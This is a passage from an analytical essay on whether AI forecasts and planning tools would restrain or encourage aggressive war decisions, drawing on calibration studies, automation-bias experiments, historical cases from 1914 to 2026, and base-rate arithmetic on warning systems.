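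Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they said they were certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Their 33-point error at 90% was about the same size as that of the reckless actor in the earlier example, who mistook a 40% chance of success for 70%.

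Officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whichever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them whether ISIS had killed more civilians than the Nigerian group Boko Haram, and others whether Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average probabilities they gave added up to 110% instead of 100%. Two governments might make the same mistake if each asked whether it would win a war. In the earlier bargaining example, they could still reach a deal if their estimates added up to 110%, because they would lose more than the extra ten percentage points by fighting.

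Some of the officials first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the officials who had not read this (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from claiming less certainty. They still scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasts. The officials answered quickly and intuitively, with nothing at stake. Most of the questions were about facts rather than forecasts, although officials were even more overconfident on the forecasts.

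These results give the hopeful view some support. If a president's advisers are sure that a raid is safe, a well-calibrated system's estimate of a 20% risk could prevent a disaster. But a president who has learned to distrust confident advisers may become less cautious when a system with a better record estimates that the risk is small.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it does better than people. Both can be deadly. In 2003, errors in the automated identification system of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner even though the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

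Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people rely too much or too little on AI advice, using 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. A minister who has used a chatbot to draft speeches might therefore be more likely to rely too much on an AI forecast than one who has never used a chatbot.

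Military training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to the bias. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may be the reason but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also did the task in May 2025, about two years after the public, and by then many people were much more familiar with AI. And a cadet identifying an aircraft has no political reason to prefer one answer.

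Accuracy can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A government that checks its forecasting system carefully for a year and finds few mistakes might be paying little attention when the system makes a serious one.

By contrast, participants in the Carnegie Endowment's Taiwan exercise delayed decisions to question the AI's advice. *Is AI the Future of National Security?* (Chivvis, 2024) explains that the exercise simulated a Chinese blockade. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) see both benefits and risks in the delay, which could leave the United States a step behind its adversary. They add that AI could help by challenging leaders' assumptions, but could also make groupthink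 worse. One exercise with an unfamiliar AI adviser can't show whether leaders would keep questioning the AI after it had been right for a year.

### When the system recommends a war

A planning system may also recommend a decision, and its recommendation may depend heavily on the odds. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to play a leader deciding whether to intervene in another country. He wrote five scenarios, ranging from a humanitarian intervention to a war over spheres of influence, and varied seven facts in every combination. He ran each of the 640 versions 100 times, with answers on a scale from 0 (definitely not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

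The average score was 35. It rose by about 26 points when 65% of the public supported the war instead of 25%, and by about 23 when the chance of a quick victory was at least 70% instead of at most 30%. International condemnation lowered the score by only about 9 points, heavy military deaths by 8, economic damage by 7 and heavy civilian deaths by 6. A closing window of opportunity made almost no difference.

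Chupilkin then gave the spheres-of-influence scenario to four other models and called the results "remarkably consistent". But a high chance of victory raised GPT-4o mini's score by 25 points and GPT-4o's by less than 2, and lowered Claude Sonnet 3.5's by about 8. He suspects Sonnet had trouble with the scenario. A closing window of opportunity raised Sonnet's score by 19 points. A leader who switched systems could get different advice from the same facts. All five models are now old, and current ones may respond differently to these facts.

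This matters most when the same system estimates the odds and recommends a decision. If it overestimates the chance of victory, the leader sees a reassuring number and then a recommendation based on it, and may mistake them for two separate reasons to attack.

### When numbers restrain a leader

Leaders will not all react to a number the same way. In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, Johnson (2026) borrows psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between foxes, who think flexibly and in probabilities, and hedgehogs, who rely on a fixed doctrine. Johnson argues that the two types would differ in when they trusted, questioned or overrode the same machine advice in a nuclear crisis. A fox who saw a 4% forecast might ask how often such forecasts had been wrong, while a hedgehog might accept it if it suited his doctrine and otherwise ignore it, as Japan's leaders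 ignored gloomy estimates in 1941.

Numerical forecasts seem most likely to restrain a leader when the danger is substantial, her advisers would otherwise have described it in reassuring words, and she can afford to wait. They are most likely to encourage a gamble when the stated risk is very small, the system is usually right, the screen shows no disagreement, and earlier gambles have gone well. None of these experiments tested that second combination, which would become more common as forecasting systems improved.

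## Past cases in which planning tools fed aggressive decisions

Experiments can show how officials react to a number, but the participants don't risk losing a war. Governments have used planning tools in real decisions for more than a century, mostly without AI. The questions in each case are what the analysts concluded, whether they were right, who saw their work, and what it changed.

### Germany's timetables

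Before 1914, the German General Staff had probably the most advanced planning system in the world. Its officers tested plans in war games, and its railway section wrote timetables for moving the whole army to the frontier. Alfred von Schlieffen, who retired as chief around the end of 1905, left a memorandum on sending a huge right wing through neutral territory to destroy the French army. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, planned to beat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia. Historians still dispute how closely Moltke followed Schlieffen.

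The German General Staff forecast its own army's movements very well, and in August 1914 the trains ran largely on schedule, but it was much worse at forecasting its enemies. Russia invaded East Prussia sooner than the Germans expected, and the French and British stopped the German advance at the Marne in September. The planners had seen some of the danger. Schlieffen had written that the army was too weak for the task, and Moltke had told the Kaiser years earlier that the next war would be long and exhausting.

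Few civilians knew the plan's details. The chancellor apparently learned only at the end of July 1914 that it required an attack on the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilisation. On 1 August, the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and asked Moltke to send the army east instead. Moltke answered that he could not improvise the deployment of a million men. In 1913, his staff had stopped updating its separate plan for a war in the east. Although the timetables gave Germany no reason to fight, they left its leaders only one way to do so, which brought in Belgium and so helped bring in Britain.

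### Japan's forecasts of defeat

In the summer of 1941, about 35 young officials, officers and company employees at Japan's Total War Research Institute, a government school, formed a mock cabinet and played out a war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would do well at first, then run short of ships and materials, and lose. They presented this to the real cabinet in late August. According to the trainees' later recollections, which the writer Naoki Inose collected, the army minister, Hideki Tojo, replied that it was only a desk exercise and that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either.

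After its defeat by Soviet forces at Nomonhan in 1939, the army began its own study, telling Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru to gather economists and prepare for economic warfare against Britain and the United States. *陸軍秋丸機関による経済研究の結論*, a paper on the unit's conclusions by the economic historian Kuniaki Makino (牧野), describes how the unit recruited economists of rival schools. A leading member, Hiromi Arisawa, was on bail on a charge of subversion.

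At first the estimates restrained the army. Around the end of 1940, the economists reported that Japan could not fight a war twice the size of its existing war in China. In January 1941, another army section judged that Japan could probably manage up to two years of war in Southeast Asia if it avoided fighting the Soviet Union, but that a long war with Britain and the United States would be very dangerous. By June, according to Makino, officers agreed that they wanted to advance south by force but could not, and the army and navy adopted a policy meant to avoid provoking Britain and the United States.

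In July, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's leaders had not expected this to lead to war, but the United States responded by cutting off their oil. Tojo then asked for a new estimate that assumed war would begin on 1 November. The planners still had no confidence in anything beyond the first two years, but by then opinion was moving towards war.

Akimaru's unit briefed army leaders on its main findings that same July. According to Makino's study of the surviving report on Britain and America, *『英米合作経済抗戦力調査』（陸軍秋丸機関報告書）*, the unit argued that Britain could not sustain the war alone, but that the two countries together could, with about $8 billion of munitions to spare for others. The economists also found two weaknesses. The Allies would need 12 to 18 months to reach full output, and Britain's supplies had to cross the Atlantic. They reasoned that because the two countries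 could build at most about 6 million tons of shipping in 1943, sinking more than 500,000 tons a month would eventually cut Britain off.

The shipbuilding estimate was far too low. The economists had added each country's record output from just after the First World War, about 4.1 million tons for the United States and 2.1 million for Britain. Welding and prefabrication had since made shipbuilding much faster, and American yards alone built 12.5 million tons in 1943. The Axis would have had to sink more than a million tons a month to match that output.

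The planners also underestimated how long Japan could fight. Okazaki and Okubo find that it kept fighting for more than three and a half years, partly by building merchant ships faster and replacing imported materials with domestic ones.

Makino shows that later army documents referred openly to the report, which undercuts Arisawa's claim, believed for decades, that the army burned it because it was inconvenient. He thinks readers could interpret the report almost any way they liked. In it, a long war looked hopeless, but the Axis might at least beat Britain if Germany defeated the Soviet Union in about two months and used Soviet resources. In November, the government adopted a plan for ending the war that closely resembled the unit's advice, which was to cut off Britain's supplies and hope that the United States would then negotiate. In Makino's view, the unit's economists, who had looked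 hard for the best way to wage a war, never questioned the war itself.

### Why accurate warnings still favoured a gamble

Japan's leaders had doubts about winning when they went to war. Saito (齊藤, 2014), in *リアリズムとリベラリズムの相克*, quotes an official's note of a meeting in late July 1941 at which the navy's chief of staff urged war on Emperor Hirohito. The navy had promised victory in its papers, but when Hirohito asked about a long war, the chief of staff admitted that he could not see how to win one. Wada, in *Japanese Perspective of Total War*, writes that army and navy planners predicted a long war. *Planning for War* examines why staff officers who had carefully studied Japan's weaknesses then ignored what they had learned.

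In his 2018 book about the economists, Makino offers an explanation based on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose under risk. In one of their experiments, 92% of participants preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble's average loss was 3,200. Japan's leaders thought that without oil they faced slow and certain decline. War would probably end in disaster, but it offered a small chance that Germany would win in Europe and that the Americans would lose the will to fight. Makino adds that groups often settle on riskier choices than their members would make alone. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, also applies prospect theory to the army's choice, which he thinks is impossible to explain if Japan was a rational decision-maker.

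Suppose that Japan would lose 80 units by avoiding war, 100 by fighting and being defeated, and nothing by fighting and securing a favourable peace. If war has a 10% chance of producing that peace, the average loss from war is 90, so a government that compares averages stays out. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants would probably have fought. If economists correctly showed that avoiding war would mean losing 95, even the government that compares averages would fight. Accurate forecasts of both options can therefore make a desperate war more attractive. In 1941, Japan's leaders heard about both the shortage of oil and the strength of the United States.

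Japan's decision-making process also mattered. *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's review of Eri Hotta's history of 1941, describes a process so complicated that nobody felt responsible for starting the war. *特集「リスク選択とデモクラシー」に寄せて* (Tsuneki 恒木, 2019) introduces work on whether this lack of leadership made risky options more tempting.

A bold operational plan may also have helped bring about Japan's war with the United States. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto knew American strength firsthand and reputedly opposed the war, but he pushed hard for his plan to attack Pearl Harbor. In *日米戦争勃発と山本五十六に関する一考察*, Matsukawa (松川) suggests that starting the war might have been difficult without the plan.

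### The dice at Midway

In the spring of 1942, the Japanese navy held a war game to rehearse its attack on the American base at Midway. According to two officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, a throw of the dice gave American bombers nine hits and sank two Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, overruled the result and cut the nine hits to three, which left only one carrier sunk. He later returned that carrier to the game. In the real battle that June, American planes sank four Japanese carriers.

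Ugaki's ruling may have been more reasonable than it sounds. The bombers in the game flew from Midway itself, and in the battle the planes based there hit no carriers. Planes from American carriers sank the four Japanese carriers. Fuchida is also an unreliable witness on some other parts of the battle. But he and Okumiya recalled that the umpires consistently ruled in Japan's favour, which is harder to defend than correcting one unlikely throw of the dice.

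The war game raised the right question about what the fleet would do if American carriers appeared while its planes were attacking Midway. The officers who needed that warning heard it, but it changed very little. Yamamoto wanted half the aircraft kept ready to attack ships. During the battle, the carrier commander began rearming those aircraft for another strike on the island, and then learned that American ships were nearby.

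### Vietnam by numbers

In September 1964, senior American officials, including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, also took part in a Pentagon war game, Sigma II, that came close to predicting their own war. In the game, the American side bombed North Vietnam, but the North kept fighting and the United States became more deeply involved. The United States began sustained bombing the following March, with much the same result. The people who decided to bomb knew about the exercise, so secrecy cannot explain why it had so little effect.

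Once the Vietnam War had grown, officials used numbers to argue that they were winning. From 1967, American advisers graded some 12,000 hamlets every month on 18 indicators of security and development, and a computer combined the results. Late that year, officials announced that about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in reasonably secure places. Within months, the Tet Offensive struck more than 100 towns and cities. The grades measured conditions in each hamlet and were a poor guide to the enemy's plans.

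Other Pentagon analysts used numbers to argue for restraint. Alain Enthoven's systems analysis office found that communist forces started most of the fighting and could therefore limit their own losses. If so, sending more American troops would not wear them down. In 1967, President Johnson approved only a fraction of the roughly 200,000 extra troops his commander wanted. Enthoven's findings were one of several reasons.

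### Moscow's estimates before 2022

Before it invaded Ukraine, Russia had polling evidence that many Ukrainians would resist. The FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, also handled much of its political intelligence on Ukraine. In August 2022, the Washington Post reported that about half the respondents in one poll for the agency had said they were ready to defend their country. FSB officials still kept assuring the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops.

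Some of the data was encouraging for Moscow. Analysts at RUSI, a London defence institute, described survey results showing that Ukrainians had little trust in their president or parliament. Those results were probably accurate in peacetime, but the invasion changed public opinion. Within days, a Ukrainian poll put Volodymyr Zelensky's support at about 90%. A forecaster who assumed that trust would stay low would have missed the main political effect of the attack.

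Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine with a very small circle, and many of the officers who had to fight learned of it only at the last moment. The plan assumed Ukraine would collapse quickly, and some columns heading for Kyiv included riot police. Three weeks before the invasion, the retired colonel Mikhail Khodaryonok had warned in a Russian newspaper that nobody in Ukraine would greet the army with flowers and that air strikes would not win the war in hours.

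It is hard to say how much the bad estimates contributed to the war. Putin may have attacked because he believed them, or officials may have written them because they knew what he wanted. Western experts made the same mistake, so flattery cannot fully explain the errors.

### AI in the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large test of generative AI in military planning, although US forces had already used Claude in Venezuela. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes how Claude works inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which finds possible targets in satellite images and other intelligence. Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. According to Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*, Maven also recommends weapons and helps assess the damage afterwards.

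According to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, officers say human analysts can examine at most 4% of the intelligence usually collected. Changing a target can also mean changing aircraft, crews and fuel, and AI can update all of these at once. In exercises, one US Army corps using AI needed only 20 people to match its best targeting performance from Iraq, which had taken more than 2,000. The Pentagon had also hired the company Strategy Robot to develop systems that search huge numbers of scenarios for promising actions.

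US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, more than 2,000 in four days and more than 3,000 in about a week. After the first day, the rate fell to a little over 330 a day. This suggests that much of the first day's total came from a list prepared in advance, and Mint gives part of the credit to months of planning. Nobody has published a comparison with a similar campaign fought without AI, so these figures cannot show how much of the speed came from Maven or Claude.

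None of this shows that an AI system advised either government to start the war. Nearly all the documented uses involve tasks like finding missile launchers, not judging whether a war is worth fighting. But help with targeting can affect the decision to attack. Before Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes, its intelligence services had spent years watching hacked traffic cameras in Tehran and listening to officials' communications, and they increasingly relied on AI to sift what they intercepted. Yishai Kohn, an Israeli defence official, told the Journal that many missions had not happened in the past because too few people were available to assess the intelligence. A government that gains the ability to kill a rival's leader may find war more tempting, even if no AI system recommends it.

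The military analyst John Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed again in Iran, even with AI. He blames an obsession with tempo. At about 500 targets a day, he calculates, reviewers would have had just under three minutes for each, too little for a person to check a machine's work. The Air Force's eventual goal of 1,000 targets an hour would leave less than four seconds. This assumes that reviewers looked at targets one at a time. Ten teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour for each target at the daily rate of 500, though the pressure to approve quickly would remain.

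Arquilla's main example is a strike on the first day that hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 150 people, 120 of them children. He says the error has been blamed on AI's use of data from before the school opened, which nobody checked against recent satellite images. Singh, citing a Financial Times report, says it is unclear whether AI played any part, and quotes a former US defence official who thought the site might have been on target lists for years. If the official is right, the original mistake may have been human, and the faster process failed to catch it.

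Arquilla's strategic argument does not depend on what happened in Minab. The number of targets struck, like the body counts in Vietnam, does not show whether the enemy is closer to giving in. Arquilla has long criticised the American way of war, and one campaign can't prove that AI-assisted bombing will always fail. But the speed of the strikes is not evidence that the campaign achieved its political aims.

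### Estimates of nuclear war for Eisenhower and Kennedy

The clearest example of analysis restraining leaders is the work of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret American group. Its job, under a presidential directive reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *NSC Report*, was to evaluate the Soviet Union's ability to inflict direct injury on the continental United States. Its members were mostly top military and CIA officials, according to the Center for Public Integrity. From 1957 to 1963, they produced an annual estimate for the president of what a nuclear war would do.

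The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) publishes summaries of the estimates. Kennedy heard his first on 20 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. It described a Soviet surprise attack that would kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright, followed by American retaliation that would kill tens of millions in the Soviet Union and China. His remark to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race," may have come after this briefing.

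The 1958 study projected 50 million American deaths but still found that the "balance of strength" would favour the United States. The 1962 study also gave the United States the advantage, whichever side attacked first. In 1963, the group gamed wars starting in each year from 1964 to 1968, some begun by an American preemptive attack and others by a Soviet one. It held key assumptions constant so that it could compare the wars. It found that neither country could avoid very severe damage, even by striking first. Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a stalemate and that preemption no longer offered an advantage.

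Nobody can check these forecasts, because the war never happened. They may well have underestimated the damage, since the summaries rarely mention mass fires, which can destroy more than the blast does. Their effect on decisions is also uncertain. Kennedy received the favourable 1962 study about two months before the Cuban Missile Crisis and still chose a blockade over an attack. He seems to have cared more about the tens of millions of deaths than about which side would be stronger afterwards. A leader who cared less about the deaths might have found the same study encouraging.

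The group's work also served war planning. Eisenhower thought there was a "human limit" to the devastation people could endure, but he asked for a study of which targets would best deter the Soviet Union. That study led to the first comprehensive American nuclear war plan, which kept an option for preemption even after 1963. The American Prospect (1994) read the 1961 briefing as a plan for a first strike, but the National Security Archive says this confuses analysis with war planning done elsewhere. Defence secretary Robert McNamara had the group abolished in early 1965 after a study he disliked, though he gave efficiency as the reason.

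### Wars that did not happen

Warnings look almost useless in these cases partly because the cases include only attacks that went ahead. Suppose analysts warn against 100 proposed attacks and persuade leaders to abandon 60. The other 40 become wars. A historian who studied only those 40 would conclude that warnings never stop an attack.

Abandoned attacks leave fewer records than wars do, and governments often keep those records secret. The National Security Archive needed more than 12 years to obtain even the summaries of the nuclear estimates. Records of wars survive partly by luck. Makino, for example, found one volume of the Akimaru report for sale on a second-hand book website in 2014. Planners' memories are also unreliable, because a planner whose country lost has good reason to recall that he predicted the defeat, as Arisawa's story about the burned report suggests.

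The list also leaves out attacks that succeeded partly because of good analysis. In early 1940, German officers war-gamed an advance through the Ardennes. An intelligence officer, Ulrich Liss, played the French and British commanders as slow to respond, and the results helped persuade the chief of staff, Franz Halder, to support the plan. The Allied commanders did respond slowly, and France fell in six weeks.

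One way to reduce the problem is to compare decisions by the same government. Japan's army had similar estimates of its own strength in the spring and autumn of 1941. Those estimates helped persuade officers not to attack in the spring, but not in the autumn, after the oil embargo had made staying at peace look like a slow defeat.

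## Would AI analysis end surprise attack?

The Japanese attack that followed, on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, became the classic example of a failed warning. Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, studied the American records for her book *Pearl Harbor* (1962) and found that officials had plenty of evidence that Japan was about to strike. Codebreakers had read a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu exactly where ships lay in the harbour. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and the same offices were handling a mass of other messages, many of which pointed to Southeast Asia. Wohlstetter called the useful clues signals and the rest noise. The signals were easy to pick out after the attack, but beforehand each had several harmless explanations.

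In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that the major failures came mainly from leaders' psychology and much less from analysts missing the relevant data. He wrote that leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He also doubted the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate, because they take up leaders' time or create new problems.

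Strategic warning is notice, given before an attack begins, that an adversary is preparing to attack. Someone has to collect and interpret the signs, and leaders have to believe the interpretation and respond in time. AI should help a great deal if the main problem is picking out the signs from the noise, since software can read far more messages than any staff. It will help less if leaders reject warnings that are already clear.

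### What AI can add at each step

AI's clearest advantage is in collection. It can translate foreign news, compare satellite images and flag whatever has changed since yesterday. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by an American and a British research institute, suggests using data from dating apps to map troop movements. But software can't analyse photographs that nobody took. In 1962, the United States went 38 days without flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba because officials disagreed about how dangerous the flights were (Brenner, *Myth of the AI Oracle*, 2026).

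Without those photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles in Cuba, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, thinks a system trained only on past events would tend to make the same mistake. Balakrishnan and colleagues say most conflict datasets hold a few dozen cases, or hundreds at best, while a good model would need tens of thousands. The US military's Raven Sentry, which predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, had an easier task because those attacks were frequent.

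Some existing tools score a country's risk of instability years ahead, but those that predict where an event will happen look only days or weeks ahead, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues. They compare the problem to a forest fire, in which AI can track how much dry wood has piled up but can't predict when someone will strike a match. Officials may also learn little from a long-range score. About 90% of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier conflict in the same country, according to researchers cited in Tollast's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023), so a model can do well by listing countries that have just had a conflict. Conflicts in countries that have been at peace for years are much harder to predict.

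It is less clear that AI would make leaders believe a correct warning. Stanley McChrystal, a retired American general who advises the AI company Rhombus Power, told Tollast that clear indicators stop decision-makers from pretending that nothing is likely to happen. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects trust to change over time. People may trust a new system too much at first, and then too little after it has improved.

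Too much trust in AI nearly led American forces to seize a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. An intelligence report had placed nuclear components for Iran on board, and aircraft were already in the air when officials realised that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*, which relays a CNN report. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* explains that the analyst had then used AI again to turn the chatbot's answer into a standard intelligence report. The format made the false claim look like real intelligence, and officials caught the error only because they looked more closely at where the report came from.

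In the last step, response, AI can help a government decide where to put limited forces, which Brenner counts among AI's strengths. It helps less with the politics. The Cipher Brief's *The Warning Paradox* points out that an official who acts on a false warning suffers visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one spreads across many people. An official who cares mostly about his career may therefore wait for more certainty than any system can give him.

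### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system would mostly raise false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a country is attacked in one month out of 1,000, and its warning system catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet months. Over 1,000 months, or about 83 years, the system would catch an average of 0.95 attacks and raise 19.98 false alarms (2% of 999 quiet months). About 4.5% of its alarms would therefore be correct (0.95/(0.95 + 19.98)).

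| Share of quiet months with a false alarm | False alarms in 1,000 months | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 20.0 | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

Catching every attack instead of 95% of them would raise the chance that an alarm is real only from 4.5% to 4.8%. For that chance to reach 50%, the system would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. That rate would also be hard to verify, because a single country would have to run the system for decades. Developers could pool results from many countries, but a low false-alarm rate in Portugal is weak evidence of a low rate in Taiwan.

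An alarm with a 4.5% chance of being right is still useful. It raises the estimated chance of an attack 45-fold and justifies any precaution that would save more than 22 times its cost if the attack came. Dispersing aircraft would probably meet that standard, but calling up every reservist might not. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Middle East war that military planners should not count on receiving a clear warning. The arithmetic supports this, because a government that acts only on near-certainty would ignore almost every alarm, including the real one.

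A second system with the same accuracy would help if its errors were independent of the first's. If it also raised an alarm, the estimated chance of an attack would rise from 4.5% to about 69%. In practice, both systems would probably react to the same large military exercise, and the second alarm would then add very little information.

Alarms are also more likely to be right in a crisis. If one crisis month in 20 brings an attack, an alarm from the original system is right about 71% of the time. But both sides move troops during a crisis, so the system will probably raise more false alarms. If it raised them in 20% of the crisis months without an attack, an alarm would be right only 20% of the time.

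Leaders may start to ignore warnings after many false alarms, and an attacker can speed this up by staging exercises. If exercises raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%, an alarm is right less than 1% of the time. The defender could adjust its software to ignore exercises, but it might then miss one that turns into an attack. Taiwan already faces this problem. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) describes how governments in the region watched for signs of escalation after China's exercise around the island in May 2024. Each exercise that ends without an attack gives them a reason to worry less about the next one.

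### Where the warnings broke down

Before the 1973 war, Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal and called up reservists only to send them home. In May, Israel raised its readiness at considerable expense, and no attack came. In October, Israel had ample evidence that Egypt meant to cross the canal, but mainly it misread that evidence. The head of its military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not take the risk, because he believed it would not fight until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. An AI system might have given an attack a 20% chance instead of almost none, unless its designers had built in the same assumption about Egyptian strategy.

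Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American analysts interpreted the evidence correctly, and the failure came later. By October 2021 they thought a major attack was likely. The CIA's director flew to Moscow to deliver a warning, and Washington published intelligence it would normally have kept secret. American officials were less successful with the date, suggesting 20 January and then 16 February before the invasion began on 24 February. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* notes that critics mocked the American statements with the story of the boy who cried wolf.

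Many governments with access to these warnings still doubted them. Ukraine's president thought Vladimir Putin was probably bluffing. Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the east, which helped Russia gain an initial advantage of about 12 to 1 in the north. Germany's intelligence chief was in Kyiv when the invasion began. French military intelligence expected Russia to choose another option because conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost.

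The French correctly judged how much invading Ukraine would hurt Russia, but they assumed Putin would see this too and wrongly concluded that he would not invade. An AI system that predicts the course of a war well could make the same error, because predicting what a reckless attacker will do requires predicting his mistakes. An actor who is aggressive but not reckless should be easier to anticipate in this respect, although he may also be better at hiding his plans.

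The response was slow as well. The Cipher Brief complains that the strongest sanctions and most of the lethal aid came only after Russian forces had crossed the border. There was a case for holding back the sanctions, since they deter less once imposed, but this does not explain the delay in sending weapons.

Israel had some of the most advanced surveillance in the world before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to CBS News' *What links Israel's Oct. 7 and America's Pearl Harbor and 9/11 disasters?*, Israel had obtained Hamas's plan a year earlier. A soldier at the border had reported for months that Hamas seemed to be preparing an attack. In the final hours, some Hamas leaders went underground, commandos gathered, and fighters switched on Israeli SIM cards. A former senior intelligence official told CBS News that Israel had a lot of information but misunderstood it. Israelis still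 dispute whether regional allies also warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who denies it.

Software might have connected the SIM cards with the other signs faster than people did in the middle of the night. It would have had more trouble with the assumption that Hamas wanted to avoid a major war, which Hamas encouraged by staying out of a round of fighting earlier that year. Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, attributes the surprise partly to Hamas's deception and considers it very similar to 1973. In JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, a former lieutenant colonel in Israeli military intelligence writes that intelligence had become like a crystal ball that gave policymakers confidence. An AI system with a good record could have the same effect. He also calls the disaster a preventable chain of failures, whereas Betts would probably say that some such failure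 was bound to happen eventually.

The surprise operations of 2024 to 2026 were different because the victims already knew they had an enemy who might attack. Russia had been at war with Ukraine for more than two years when Ukrainian troops entered its Kursk region in August 2024. In June 2025, Ukraine struck Russian bombers with drones it had smuggled across Russia in trucks. That operation succeeded mainly by evading intelligence collection, since a few trucks among many thousands leave almost no trace. Israel attacked Iran that same month, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The planned meeting had made an attack that week seem less likely.

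Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, a strike was so widely expected that a newspaper had been asking chatbots to predict the date. Iran's leaders knew without AI that war was possible, but they did not know when it would start or that the first strikes would kill Ali Khamenei.

The historian Azar Gat (2024) claims in *Strategic Surprise—Always?* that surprise succeeded every time anyone attempted it in the 20th century. This cannot apply to every battle, since American codebreakers knew of Japan's plan to attack Midway. His count may also omit abandoned attacks. Even if Gat's claim is only mostly true, a century of improvements in intelligence collection did little to prevent surprise.

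### Did AI predict the invasion of Ukraine?

Several companies and researchers say that their AI systems predicted recent wars. Anshu Roy, the head of Rhombus Power, told Tollast that the company's Guardian system warned of the invasion of Ukraine months in advance. He said that in late 2021 the system detected unusual activity at important locations and examined details as fine as local business transactions near Russian forces. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite these predictions as a promising example, but describe them only as "reportedly accurate".

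Rhombus may well have been right, but its claim does not show that AI gave better warning than people did. US officials had reached the same conclusion by October 2021, and on 3 December the Washington Post reported that Russia could soon have as many as 175,000 troops near the border. A better test would be whether Guardian also raised an alarm in April 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine but did not invade. If it did, its later success is less impressive. Roy does not tell Tollast how often the system has warned of wars that did not happen.

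BriefGlance's *AI's Crystal Ball* reports that another company, Red Horizon, claims to have anticipated 75 days before the invasion how the crisis would escalate. That would be 11 December 2021, eight days after the Washington Post's report. Human analysts also did well. The Cipher Brief's article was written by the leader of a corporate intelligence team that, he says, correctly placed the start of the war within a 24-hour window, and his company moved its people in time.

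The Conflict Forecast project, which has analysed six million news articles, detected a surge of military discussion in Russian media in April 2023. One of its researchers said this might have signalled the mutiny by the Wagner mercenary group two months later. But Russia was in the middle of a major war, so a surge in military news could have come before many other events, and researchers who look for a match afterwards will often find one.

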